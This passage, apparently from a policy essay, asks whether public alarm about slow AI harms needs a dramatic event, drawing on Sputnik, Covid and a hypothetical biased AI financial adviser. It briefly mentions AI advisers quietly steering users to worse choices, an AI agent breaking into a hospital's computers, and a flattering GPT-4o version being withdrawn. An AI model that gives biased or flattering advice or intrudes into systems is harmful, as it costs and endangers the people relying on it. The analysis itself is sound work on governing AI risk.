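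Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why this matters for safety. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to step in. The guide also says their original essay should have been clearer that resilience, the ability to adapt to harms nobody foresaw, matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes.

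Researchers disagree about how slow the change will be. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures reveal little about what people use it for. Their guide notes that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day, though GPT-5 then raised that share sharply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the evidence is mixed. Very fast uptake suggests that the barriers to adoption are low, but the lack of visible economy-wide effects could mean either that AI is spreading slowly or that the gains are still to come. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, accepts some of the essay's points about slow diffusion but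 argues that it understates how much AI could change human life.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the speed, institutions may not use the time. A gradual harm gives them years to respond but no obvious day on which to start. The advisers' bias could also spread before society reorganises, because once 20 million people rely on an adviser, an update can reach all of them at once.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, are not confident that governments will use the time well. They complain that the American government has been reluctant to invest in resilience, and blame this partly on its difficulty in making ordinary policy. They are wary of measures that act on predicted harms, restrict people who aren't directly responsible, or bypass the normal process of government. Making the operators publish yearly tests would fit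 their approach well if someone had already found the bias. Their approach works less well in the years before that, when no harm has been demonstrated.

### Yes, but about the wrong thing

The American votes against data centres in November 2026 showed that a vivid stand-in for a diffuse harm can attract opposition. A single AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers could attract similar attention. But stopping the agent or the data centre would not change the AI advisers causing the slow harm.

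People can also blame AI for harms it didn't cause. Jedlička observes that when a company lays people off, the public's belief about whether AI was responsible matters more politically than whether it was. The reverse could happen with the advisers, if users who became slightly poorer blamed inflation, banks or the government.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that people can worry about the agent without worrying less about the advisers. But Congress could still pass a law that covers only the agent.

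Public alarm about an imperfect target can still lead to a useful response. According to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, most Americans in the 1950s were vaguely aware of the Soviet Union's atom bomb, hydrogen bomb and long-range missile test, but not deeply affected by them. In October 1957, the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An American admiral dismissed it as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", and it hurt nobody. But it made people take seriously a technological rivalry that had been developing for years, and Congress spent far more on science and education afterwards.

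How much a public scandal reduces the wider harm depends on how broad the remedy is. Suppose an AI adviser steers a pensioner into a disastrous investment, and the story makes national news. If the government then bans AI advice on investments, and those make up 5 percent of the biased recommendations, the yearly loss falls only from $800 million to $760 million. If it instead makes operators test all their advisers for bias, all 20 million users could benefit. Britain's response to the London smog was similarly broad, because cutting household smoke also made the air cleaner on ordinary days.

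### Yes, but without effect

The AI researcher Nate Soares treated Covid-19 as a test of whether governments learn from a clear warning. In early 2021, he advised people who worried about AI to use the pandemic to get governments to take biological risks seriously (*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares, 2022). One aim was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, sometimes making it more dangerous. He thought this would be far easier than restricting AI, since few people had money at stake in the research and the pandemic had just killed millions. By late 2022, he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

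Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a "law of continued failure" that would explain this. He argued that a country that protects its bank accounts with only a nine-digit number probably isn't competent enough to fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers.

Covid-19 is only one case, as several people pointed out in reply to Soares. Suppose we think governments respond well either to 6 in 10 clear warnings or to only 2 in 10. A single failure is then:

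0.8 / 0.4 = 2

times as likely if the gloomier view is right. Someone who began at even odds should move to 2 to 1, which is a real change but not a large one. Other replies listed successes, including the work to fix computers before the year 2000, the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons, and the tracking of asteroids. One person with experience of institutions added that campaigners normally expect a major reform to take 6 to 10 years, so late 2022 was early to judge. In May 2025 President Trump did suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy. That is well short of the global ban Soares wanted, but it is more than nothing.

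Preparation may explain some of the difference. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes how ChatGPT moved its writer to act, but only after years of thinking about what such a system would mean. The essay argues that several earlier warnings failed because even experts couldn't agree on what was happening. If so, the effect of a scandal about the advisers would depend on whether anyone had a test and a draft rule ready.

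A company can also respond when governments don't, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. But that update drew complaints within days, and the operators of the advisers would give up part of their income if they responded.

Alarm might also have no effect because, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people may have lost the power to act by the time they are alarmed. Jedlička reads them as assuming that AI-enhanced security forces would then prevent a revolution. The advisers alone wouldn't take away people's power to act. Someone who has lost $220 over ten years can still vote, sue or change adviser. Alarm would be useless only if the same kind of bias also affected the advice that officials, judges and newspapers relied on, or if other AI systems had taken over most work. This reason is therefore more plausible if alarm comes very late than if it comes in the fifth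 year.

### Observations that would separate the answers

The answers lead to different expectations about what happens when someone measures a slow harm, when an accident follows, and whether the slow harm then shrinks:

| Answer | After a convincing measurement, but no accident | After a sudden accident | The slow harm later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm without an event | Little concern or attention | Alarm | Shrinks only if the new rules cover it |
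| People react to growing problems | Concern and demand for action rise within a few years | They rise faster | Shrinks |
| Alarm about the wrong thing | Little attention, unless there is an obvious culprit | Alarm about the accident alone | Continues, because the rules cover something else |
| Alarm without effect | Concern may rise | Alarm | Continues, even though people demand action on it |

The best test of whether public alarm requires a dramatic event would be a well-publicised measurement of a slow AI harm, released when there was no dramatic news about AI. A lasting rise in concern about that harm would be strong evidence that alarm doesn't require such an event. To detect the rise, pollsters would need to have asked an identically worded question about the harm before the release.

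After an accident, the text of new laws would be better evidence of the effect of public alarm than polls. A law that covered only break-ins by AI agents would support the view that alarm gets directed at the wrong problem, especially if voters had also been asking for action on biased advice from AI. If a law covered biased advice and the bias kept growing, that would support the view that alarm has no effect.

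Polls can't show whether people's reactions reduce the harm, because concern could rise whether or not they do. Someone has to keep measuring the harm itself. Even if the AI's advice became less biased, public alarm might not be the cause, since a rival company could have won customers by offering better advice.
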